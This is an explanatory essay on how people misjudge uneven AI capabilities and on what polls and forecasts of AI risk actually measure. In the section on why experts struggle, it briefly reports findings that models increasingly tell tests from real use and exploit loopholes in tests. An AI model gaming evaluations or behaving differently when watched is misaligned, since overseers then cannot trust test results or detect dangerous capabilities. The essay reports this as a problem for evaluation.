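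The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the true difference in over-adoption could be anywhere from a few points to about 35. People in an earlier, larger sample also over-adopted less with the black box, but they did not choose the best plan more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans. In the later sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

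Projection can also keep people away from AI. Someone who starts out pessimistic and never uses it sees no results that could change her mind.

### Errors that look unreasonable

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot for parents that sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back would be as useless as a recommendation for baby food, but much less strange, because a person might misunderstand the question that way.

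About 900 current or expecting parents saw real mistakes made by the chatbot Dewey. Half saw more reasonable mistakes and half saw less reasonable ones, though other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. The less reasonable mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Few in either group went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%, respectively).

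If a human adviser answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food, he might be ill or drunk, and it would make sense to doubt everything else he said. But Dewey made such mistakes while giving useful answers to most questions. Stranger mistakes may even be safer in everyday use, because a parent will notice them at once.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and its failure rate on school maths is not evidence about current systems. But the experiments are about how people reason, so they remain relevant as long as AI fails where people would not.

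### Generalising from one subject to another

People do not generalise from everything they see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing an AI system answer one question changes a person's belief about how it will answer another, which they called the human generalisation function. Participants estimated the chance that a model would get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law and mathematics.

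For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would make a difference. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is because people think ability in maths and physics is related, and so generalise from one to the other, but see little connection between maths and literature.

A better model can therefore produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user works out that the first model is limited and asks it only for arithmetic. The second impresses her, so she gives it all three kinds of problem. If she asks ten of each kind, the second model gets 20 out of 30 right, while the first gets all ten of its arithmetic problems right.

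The researchers found signs of this with the models of the time, including GPT-4. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction. Newer models have since replaced those, but a more impressive system could still lead people to rely on it for the wrong tasks.

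### How uneven AI is in late 2026

Researchers call AI's capabilities jagged because a system can do some very hard tasks well and fail at some easy ones. Bengio and colleagues listed weak points at the beginning of 2026, including counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

The best recent evidence on easy tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

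Much of that drop is to be expected. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only an 89% chance of giving four right answers in a row. A casual test of such a model also reveals little, because a user who asks it ten questions has about a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that an ordinary person would find absurd to get wrong. They built each set of four from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in the spring of 2026. The best models therefore probably answer more than 97% of everyday easy questions correctly. They now rarely fail an easy written question, so a user may be right to take such a failure seriously.

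Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Models do far worse on some visual tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 11%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, though it was among the strongest models at programming. Newer models may do better. An employer who rejected Fable 5 as a programmer because it did badly on these puzzles would have made a serious mistake.

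The school-testing model assumes that a more capable system does better at everything, and current AI doesn't fit that assumption well either. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on recognising colours. Counting was hardest. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 62% of counting questions on all three attempts.

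A user who doubts one chatbot's answer might gain little by asking another. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of 24 models, examined visual tasks that at least five models had failed. On the typical task, 80% of the failures had the same cause. When two chatbots agree about a photograph, their answers are much less independent than those of two people who agree about it.

How hard a task is for people is still sometimes a useful clue to how hard it is for AI. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test based on Dutch word puzzles, found that people and models both did better when the answer was a familiar word. In *FlowBench* (2026), people were right 87% of the time when judging which of several objects were closer together, but only 71% of the time when deciding whether objects counted as "near". GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 86%, so it also did worse on the second kind of question, but its lead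 over people was about twice as large there. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. Someone who predicted the model's performance from how people did would have ranked the two kinds of question correctly but badly underestimated the model on the harder one.

### Whether people need to know how a chatbot works

Most people have only a vague idea of how chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the survey's public data, 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But when asked how a chatbot answers a question, 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes the answers.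 Only 28% chose the correct option, that it predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

The database answer has some basis, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. But people who picture a database will wrongly expect the same question to get the same answer every time, and they may assume that someone has checked whatever the chatbot tells them. Only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI system making things up.

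The correct answer, that a chatbot predicts words, can also mislead people, because they can't infer from it which problems the chatbot can solve. They might conclude that it can't do original mathematics, but the proofs of 2026 show that it can. The Navier–Stokes proof surprised even OpenAI's researchers, who know the mechanism far better.

People judge many things without knowing how they work. A passenger can tell a good driver from a bad one without understanding the engine, because she has taken many trips and knows what a bad one is like. A chatbot's user mainly needs to know that it can be fluent and still wrong, that its answers vary, and that its weaknesses differ from a person's.

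Some problems are also invisible to people who see only an AI's answers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans using 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the user asks for African countries whose names start with K, and Waso fails to name Kenya. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting or using data badly. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use AI competently without knowing about harmful practices in how companies build it.

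This ignorance matters more for predicting whether the next answer will be correct than for judging today's. If Waso missed Kenya by chance, asking again may help. If its developers trained it on poor data, it may be unreliable about a whole continent. A user couldn't tell from the first answer which was the case.

### Whether regular use makes people better judges

Regular users in the Searchlight survey were no better informed about what a chatbot does with a question. Only 27% of them said it predicts words, while 44% said it looks up the answer in a database. The hallucination question was answered correctly by 49% of users and 52% of non-users, a gap too small to mean much. Frequent users did know more about how AI learns to write, but the survey can't show whether use taught them this or whether better-informed people use AI more.

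*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks. A second group, who did the tasks, used it for 47%. People also expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

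The participants had estimated their unaided speed quite accurately, but they put the time with AI at 43 seconds when it was really 86. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a request and read the reply. The AI could easily do these tasks, so the study shows that people can know what AI can do and still misjudge whether it is useful.

In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone. Those who started with AI then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster, so a little experience made their judgement worse. However, two tasks in one session are very different from a year of daily use, and nobody told the participants how long the tasks would have taken them alone.

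People may need that kind of feedback to learn. In the delegation experiment, participants found out after every choice whether they had been right, and most ended up with the best plan. By the end, people in the black box group no longer assumed that an AI's record on hard problems indicated how it would do on easy ones. A programmer gets similar feedback when she runs code that an AI has written. Someone who asks about the causes of a war may never learn that the answer was wrong, and many such conversations could make her more confident but no more accurate.

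### Why users see an outdated sample

Even a careful user with good feedback would judge only the systems and tasks she happens to see, and those systems are usually less capable than the strongest AI.

Many people use free versions of AI tools, which usually limit access to a company's best models, and the gap can be large. On Kelly and colleagues' test of consistency, leading models and their cheaper, faster counterparts scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. People also remember old failures. ChatGPT became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and someone who gave up on chatbots then may still judge AI by that mistake.

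Everyday tasks also make improvement hard to see. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, Good Morning America reported. People mostly used chatbots to search for information, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. Suppose an old model answers 97% of such questions correctly and a much stronger new one answers 99%. If a user thinks she is equally likely to have either model, one correct answer should raise her probability that she has the new one from 50% to only 50.5%. She would learn far more from a problem that only the new model could solve, but few people have such a problem or could check the solution.

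Ordinary users cannot run thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes proof, or try the internal model that Anthropic's staff use. Someone whose chatbot has just got a train timetable wrong cannot infer from her own experience that such systems exist. She can only read about them and decide whether to believe the companies that built them.

People who rarely use AI judge it from examples that others have selected. Companies show their systems' successes, while social media users share the funniest failures. If people ask chatbots 100 million questions in a day and one answer in 10,000 is ridiculous, there will be 10,000 ridiculous answers to share. A screenshot of one shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. A company's demonstration likewise doesn't show how often the system succeeds, unless the company reveals how many attempts it made.

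### Why experts struggle too

Researchers can test the newest models with thousands of questions, but they struggle to find ones that match real use. Vafa and colleagues point out that a business owner who wants AI to answer her clients' emails will find no standard test for that. She has to guess how well a model will do from its score on something else, such as law exams.

Good scores can also be unreliable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two checks from psychological testing. Researchers give a model the same prompt several times to see whether its choices change, then test whether the result holds when they alter details that shouldn't matter. If a model's behaviour is unstable under these checks, the test can't predict what the model will do even in the same narrow setting, let alone in an office.

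Models' own behavior makes testing harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A developer could therefore release a model without discovering that it has a dangerous capability. Ordinary users are more likely to encounter a model that scores well on tests but does worse on their work.

People can misjudge what AI can do even in work they know well. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Yu and colleagues cite another in which AI tools slowed professional programmers down by 19%, contrary to expectations. Both studies used models that are now old.

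For a narrow purpose, a non-expert can sometimes get better evidence than a published score by testing the AI herself. A shopkeeper who wants AI to read her suppliers' invoices can try it on 50 old ones whose totals she already knows. If it gets all 50 right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, so she should keep checking the large bills. She should also repeat the test whenever the company changes the model. She will have learned almost nothing from these tests about whether the AI can advise her on a lease.

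## What public judgements of AI risk measure

A shopkeeper can count the mistakes an AI makes on her invoices, but she has no such record for catastrophes that haven't happened. If a pollster asks her how dangerous AI is, her answer will depend on what she means by "dangerous" and on the choices the pollster offers. In the 1970s, psychologists began studying what people mean by the word, using hazards such as handguns and nuclear power.

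### Dread, unfamiliarity and deaths

In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and co-authors, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it can kill many people at once. This approach became known as the psychometric account of risk perception.

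Many of the scores rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with two dimensions, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk in a 1987 review. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and unfair to the people it harms. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they called it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

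The team also asked 15 professional risk assessors to rate the 30 items. The civic group ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the professionals ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match), and the civic group's followed it less closely (0.62).

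Ignorance of the death toll doesn't fully explain the difference. The civic group thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but still called it the riskiest. They expected a year with a disaster to be far worse than the average.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that this account works well mainly for ratings averaged across many people, and that dread and unfamiliarity explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' ratings. Fifteen professionals are also a small sample for claims about experts in general.

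### Whether a high rating is a mistake

Some engineers and officials took these results as proof that the public was irrational. Slovic replied that lay people were answering a broader question. Suppose one factory is expected to kill one worker every ten years, and its workers know this and get extra pay for the risk. Another is expected to kill one child every ten years in a village downstream, where nobody agreed to the factory. The expected number of deaths is the same, but most people would call the second factory worse because they also consider consent and fairness. Slovic thought regulators should take those concerns seriously.

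He also pointed out that experts make value judgements when they choose what to count. Between 1950 and 1970, for example, American coal mining became safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per miner.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was less persuaded, arguing that people often fear a hazard because they can easily picture it or overlook its benefits, and that these are ordinary errors. Both views can be right about the same person. A voter who rates AI as very risky may object to companies imposing it on her, which is a value judgement, and may also overestimate how often chatbots give dangerous advice, which is a factual error. Her rating alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

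Control and consent matter to people's views of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. A loan applicant can argue with a human officer, even though a good AI system might make a fairer decision than a tired officer would.

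### Where AI falls among other hazards

AI has most of the features that raised nuclear power's scores. It is new, even its makers can't fully explain how it works, and people encounter it at work or in a bank's decisions without having chosen it. It differs from nuclear power in that hundreds of millions of people use it voluntarily every week, and that familiarity should lower its "unknown" score.

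Philipp Brauner and colleagues in Germany used a related method in a 2024 study. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 possible developments, from better health care to AI in warfare, on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In the public's overall judgements, a point of risk counted about half as much as a point of benefit, compared with only about a third as much in the experts'. A lay person would tend to value a development less than an expert would, even if they agreed on its risk and benefit.

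A single rating for "AI" combines very different hazards. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults about several of them separately. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would increase. Human extinction came last at 33%. People would have ranked extinction first if they had judged by dread alone, so they were evidently also considering how likely each harm was.

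### What polls on human survival asked

The 33% is one of several very different figures for what Americans think about AI and extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% are concerned. Politico polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September and offered them graded levels of risk, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June.

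| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned about the same threat | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
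| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

These figures are consistent. A woman who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could truthfully say she is very concerned, because 3% is high when everyone's life is at stake. She could also call the risk moderate, and she would not call extinction likely. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The words "could" and "potentially" make it easy to express concern. The 73% therefore shows that most Americans don't dismiss the possibility, but it doesn't measure how probable they think it is.

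"High risk" is ambiguous too. An engineer might call a 3% chance of a bridge collapsing a high risk, while a gambler would call a 3% chance of winning low. Nobody can turn the 33% into a probability without knowing what respondents meant by "high risk".

The Argument's poll gives a reason to doubt that even voters who call extinction "likely" mean it literally. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. So about 7% of those who expect extinction named AI, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. Someone whose doctor said an illness would probably kill her would usually rank it above the price of groceries, so many of these voters probably don't hold the belief in the way that they hold beliefs about their health, though some may think that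 politicians can't prevent extinction or that it is centuries away.

### Concern, harm and speed

Polls on AI in general vary as much. From 22 to 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac and ABC asked people to choose between good and bad, with no middle answer.

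| Poll | Negative | Both equally | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good in daily life | 53% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: bad or good for you personally | 49% | not offered | 50% |

Someone could quote the 9% to show that Americans reject AI, or the 42% to show that they are divided. The missing middle answer explains some of the gap. For it to explain the whole gap, about nine in ten people in Pew's middle group would have had to choose "good" when forced to pick. The wording probably contributes too, because people can be concerned about something and still approve of it. For example, parents are often more concerned than excited when a child starts driving, but still think it is good that she can drive.

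Roser compared five American surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. In all five, more people had a negative view than a positive one. The finding that opinion leans negative is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

The share of people in Pew's surveys who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but the question changed too. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The change in wording seems to have had little effect, since the next survey, in December 2022, found 38%. The share reached 52% by the summer of 2023, after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and has barely changed since.

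According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said AI is developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. Respondents were judging AI's pace against the pace they want, so the results don't measure how fast they think AI is improving. A teacher may think chatbots are improving slowly but still too fast for her school to rewrite its exams in time.

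The answer also doesn't show what people want done. Support for halting AI looks much larger when a poll doesn't offer slowing down as an option. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for AI companies, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Politico offered a pause or unabated development, and 48% chose the pause.

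### How a question helps create its answer

Polling relies on people having an opinion before they are asked. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, so many people changed sides and changed back that their answers looked almost random. Converse concluded that a minority held stable opinions and that many of the rest had none, but answered anyway out of politeness or embarrassment. He called such answers "non-attitudes". In a later experiment, researchers in Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion on it.

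Other scholars thought Converse was too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make firm opinions look unstable. John Zaller suggested in 1992 that people usually hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind first. A nurse can have real views about AI that no single number sums up, because she will sound more hopeful after reading about AI finding tumours than she did the day before, when she read about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide.

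Many people's views of AI are probably like this. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March how much they know about AI, 34% said "just some" and 19% said "hardly anything". Yet in September 98% of respondents said how concerned they were about human survival. People choose "not sure" more often when a pollster offers it. In a 50-state survey described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than a third chose it when asked whether federal rules on AI would go too far or not far enough.

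Stable totals don't prove that individuals have stable opinions. If half the population answered Pew's question by tossing a coin every year, the national figures would hardly change from year to year. But random answers would not lean towards concern in every survey, whatever the wording. Enough people are really worried to shift the totals, even if many others make up an answer on the spot.

Numerical questions add another difficulty, because people treat the scale as a hint. In a 1985 study, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched. When the answers ranged from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose the highest answer. When the lowest answer was "up to two and a half hours", 38% reported watching more than that. People assumed that the middle of the scale described a typical viewer and chose their answers accordingly.

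This may help explain why the XPT's public sample gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds than when asked for percentages, a gap as large as that between 5% and 1 in 20 million. To someone who thinks in whole percentages, 1% looks like the smallest possible answer. A person asked for "1 in how many" has to supply a large number and may think of lotteries. Neither set of answers is strong evidence of what the public believes, and averaging them would not help.

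Experts' estimates also seem to depend on how a question divides up the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk separately. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower than that, but LEAP's experts gave a far lower chance when asked about one broad event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median forecast as 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their forecasts of its timing imply only about a 16% chance by 2031. The two studies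 asked different experts, which may explain some of the gap, but psychologists have often found that people give higher total probabilities when a question splits an outcome into parts.

### A lecture at Harvard

If many people have no settled estimate of AI risk, they might form one after hearing an hour of argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience.

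About 180 people came, and the researchers could match answers from before and after for 89 of them. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if reported by midpoints, but the ranges exaggerate the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

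Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Average confidence also rose, especially among newcomers.

The 50% figure is almost no evidence of what the public thinks, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Beforehand, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. The question put to the audience also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which makes higher answers more likely.

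The changes are better evidence, since each person is compared with herself. Still, some people may have raised their answers because they had just listened to the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. A sceptical lecture might have moved the same newcomers the other way, but no comparison group heard one. There was also no later survey to check whether the new estimates lasted.

### Views in other countries

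Americans are unusually negative about AI. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products make them nervous, so at least 11% agreed with both statements. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous, while people in North America and Europe tended to be less excited and more nervous. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year.

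Ipsos's 59% is not comparable with Pew's 9%, because Ipsos asked about products that people can already buy and invited them to agree with a favourable statement, which some people do out of habit. Pew's surveys, which ask the same question in every country, still find less concern in many of the 24 other countries than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

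Countries also differ in how much people trust their government to regulate AI. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 54% across all the countries and 81% in Singapore. The US figure depends on the wording of the question. When Pew asked in the same spring whether people trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, 44% of Americans said they did.

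### Why the public expects slower progress but worse effects

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panel whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said yes. Yet the public expected slower progress than the experts, with a median date of 2037 rather than 2030 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks. This seems odd, because people who think AI will stay weak might be expected to worry less about it.

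The public does worry less than experts about disasters. In LEAP, the public's median probability for the AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* measured how many people thought AI likely to cause major harm to humans, rather than the probability they gave it. In its 2024 surveys, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought such harm likely. Because the measures differ, this result doesn't necessarily contradict LEAP's. Pew also left "major harm" undefined, so a respondent could have been thinking of mass unemployment.

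Expecting both slow AI progress and bad effects is much easier to reconcile if benefits need more capable AI than harms do. A system that cures cancer has to be very good, but an employer can replace a call centre with a mediocre chatbot, and a fraudster can use one to write letters. In Pew's surveys, 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought AI was very likely to make people more productive. Someone who expects few gains and has already seen fake pictures and worse customer service can reasonably expect slow progress and bad effects.

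The size of the gap also depends on who answers and what options they are given. In Pew's surveys, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected a positive effect over 20 years, a gap of 39 points, compared with 15.5 points in LEAP. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and almost half the public chose one of these. LEAP's public participants were also more diligent and were paid to think about forecasts, and they answered two years later.

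Differences in values may explain part of the remaining gap. In LEAP, about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but the two groups may have differed on how much that loss matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Forecasters expected almost no change in life satisfaction. People could accept these forecasts and still disagree about how good that future would be. But the groups also disagreed about facts, since 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems.

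Exposure to losses could explain some of the evidence. The widest gaps between experts and the public in Pew's surveys concerned work and the economy. For example, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. Concern has also grown fastest among adults under 30, who are just starting their careers. McClain and Park report that their concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%.

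Education complicates this explanation. *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* (da Costa) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which college graduates used AI most and worried most about losing jobs to it. But in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters (reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026), more educated voters were less negative about AI. Graduates may think they have more to gain from AI as well as more to lose. People also look beyond their own prospects when they judge AI. In ABC's poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them, while 57% said it was bad for society.

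People who distrust AI companies have a reason to expect that others will get the gains from AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. CBS News (2026) asked in May what the companies are trying to do, and 78% said the companies want to replace human workers, 78% said they want more power for themselves, and 71% said they want to advance science and medicine. At least 49% must therefore have said that the companies want both more power and scientific progress. Someone who believes both could trust the promises about new medicines and still expect to end up worse off. The United States has low trust and high concern, and Singapore has the reverse, which fits this explanation, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

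Partisanship has changed who worries about AI, but not how many people do. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans, while the national figure was 52% in both years. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans accounted for most of the change. Both parties' voters had watched the same technology develop, so some were probably following politicians, including President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Party is a poor explanation for the gap between experts and the public, but some changes in polls may reflect partisanship rather than evidence about AI.

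Experts may also be optimistic because they profit from AI, or because people who expect it to do harm rarely choose to work on it. In Pew's 2024 survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected a positive effect, compared with 55% of those at universities. That difference is consistent with self-interest, but it is much smaller than the gap between experts and the public. The superforecasters are stronger evidence against both explanations, because they were more optimistic than the experts even though most have no career in AI.

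The difference between men and women among Pew's experts was much larger, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting a positive effect. In 1994, Slovic and his colleagues found a similar pattern in how people judged older hazards. About 30% of white American men rated nearly every risk as very low, and these men tended to be richer, better educated and more trusting of institutions than other people. Slovic suggested that they saw less danger partly because they had more control over technologies and gained more from them. The same may be true of many AI experts and superforecasters, regardless of what their employers pay them.

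## How accurate the public, experts and practised forecasters have been

Some of the forecasts that experts and superforecasters made about AI have now come due. Experts did badly in an earlier test of forecasts. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that distinguished analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock collected forecasts that he could check later, and concluded in a 2005 book that the average expert had been about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. He later identified the superforecasters, who did much better, mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within about a year. They have had far less practice at forecasting AI.

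### The settled questions of the XPT

Participants in the XPT made their forecasts in 2022, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. For these four, the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. For the two climate questions, it gives each group's median forecast. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

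| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | AI scored much higher than expected |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | AI scored much higher than expected |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | AI scored much higher than expected |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
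| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On average, superforecasters gave the four AI results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Their forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in every row of the table. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect change. People who believe in a technology are also more likely to work in it.

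The four AI results in the XPT are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models raised scores on all the tests, so anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong on all four.

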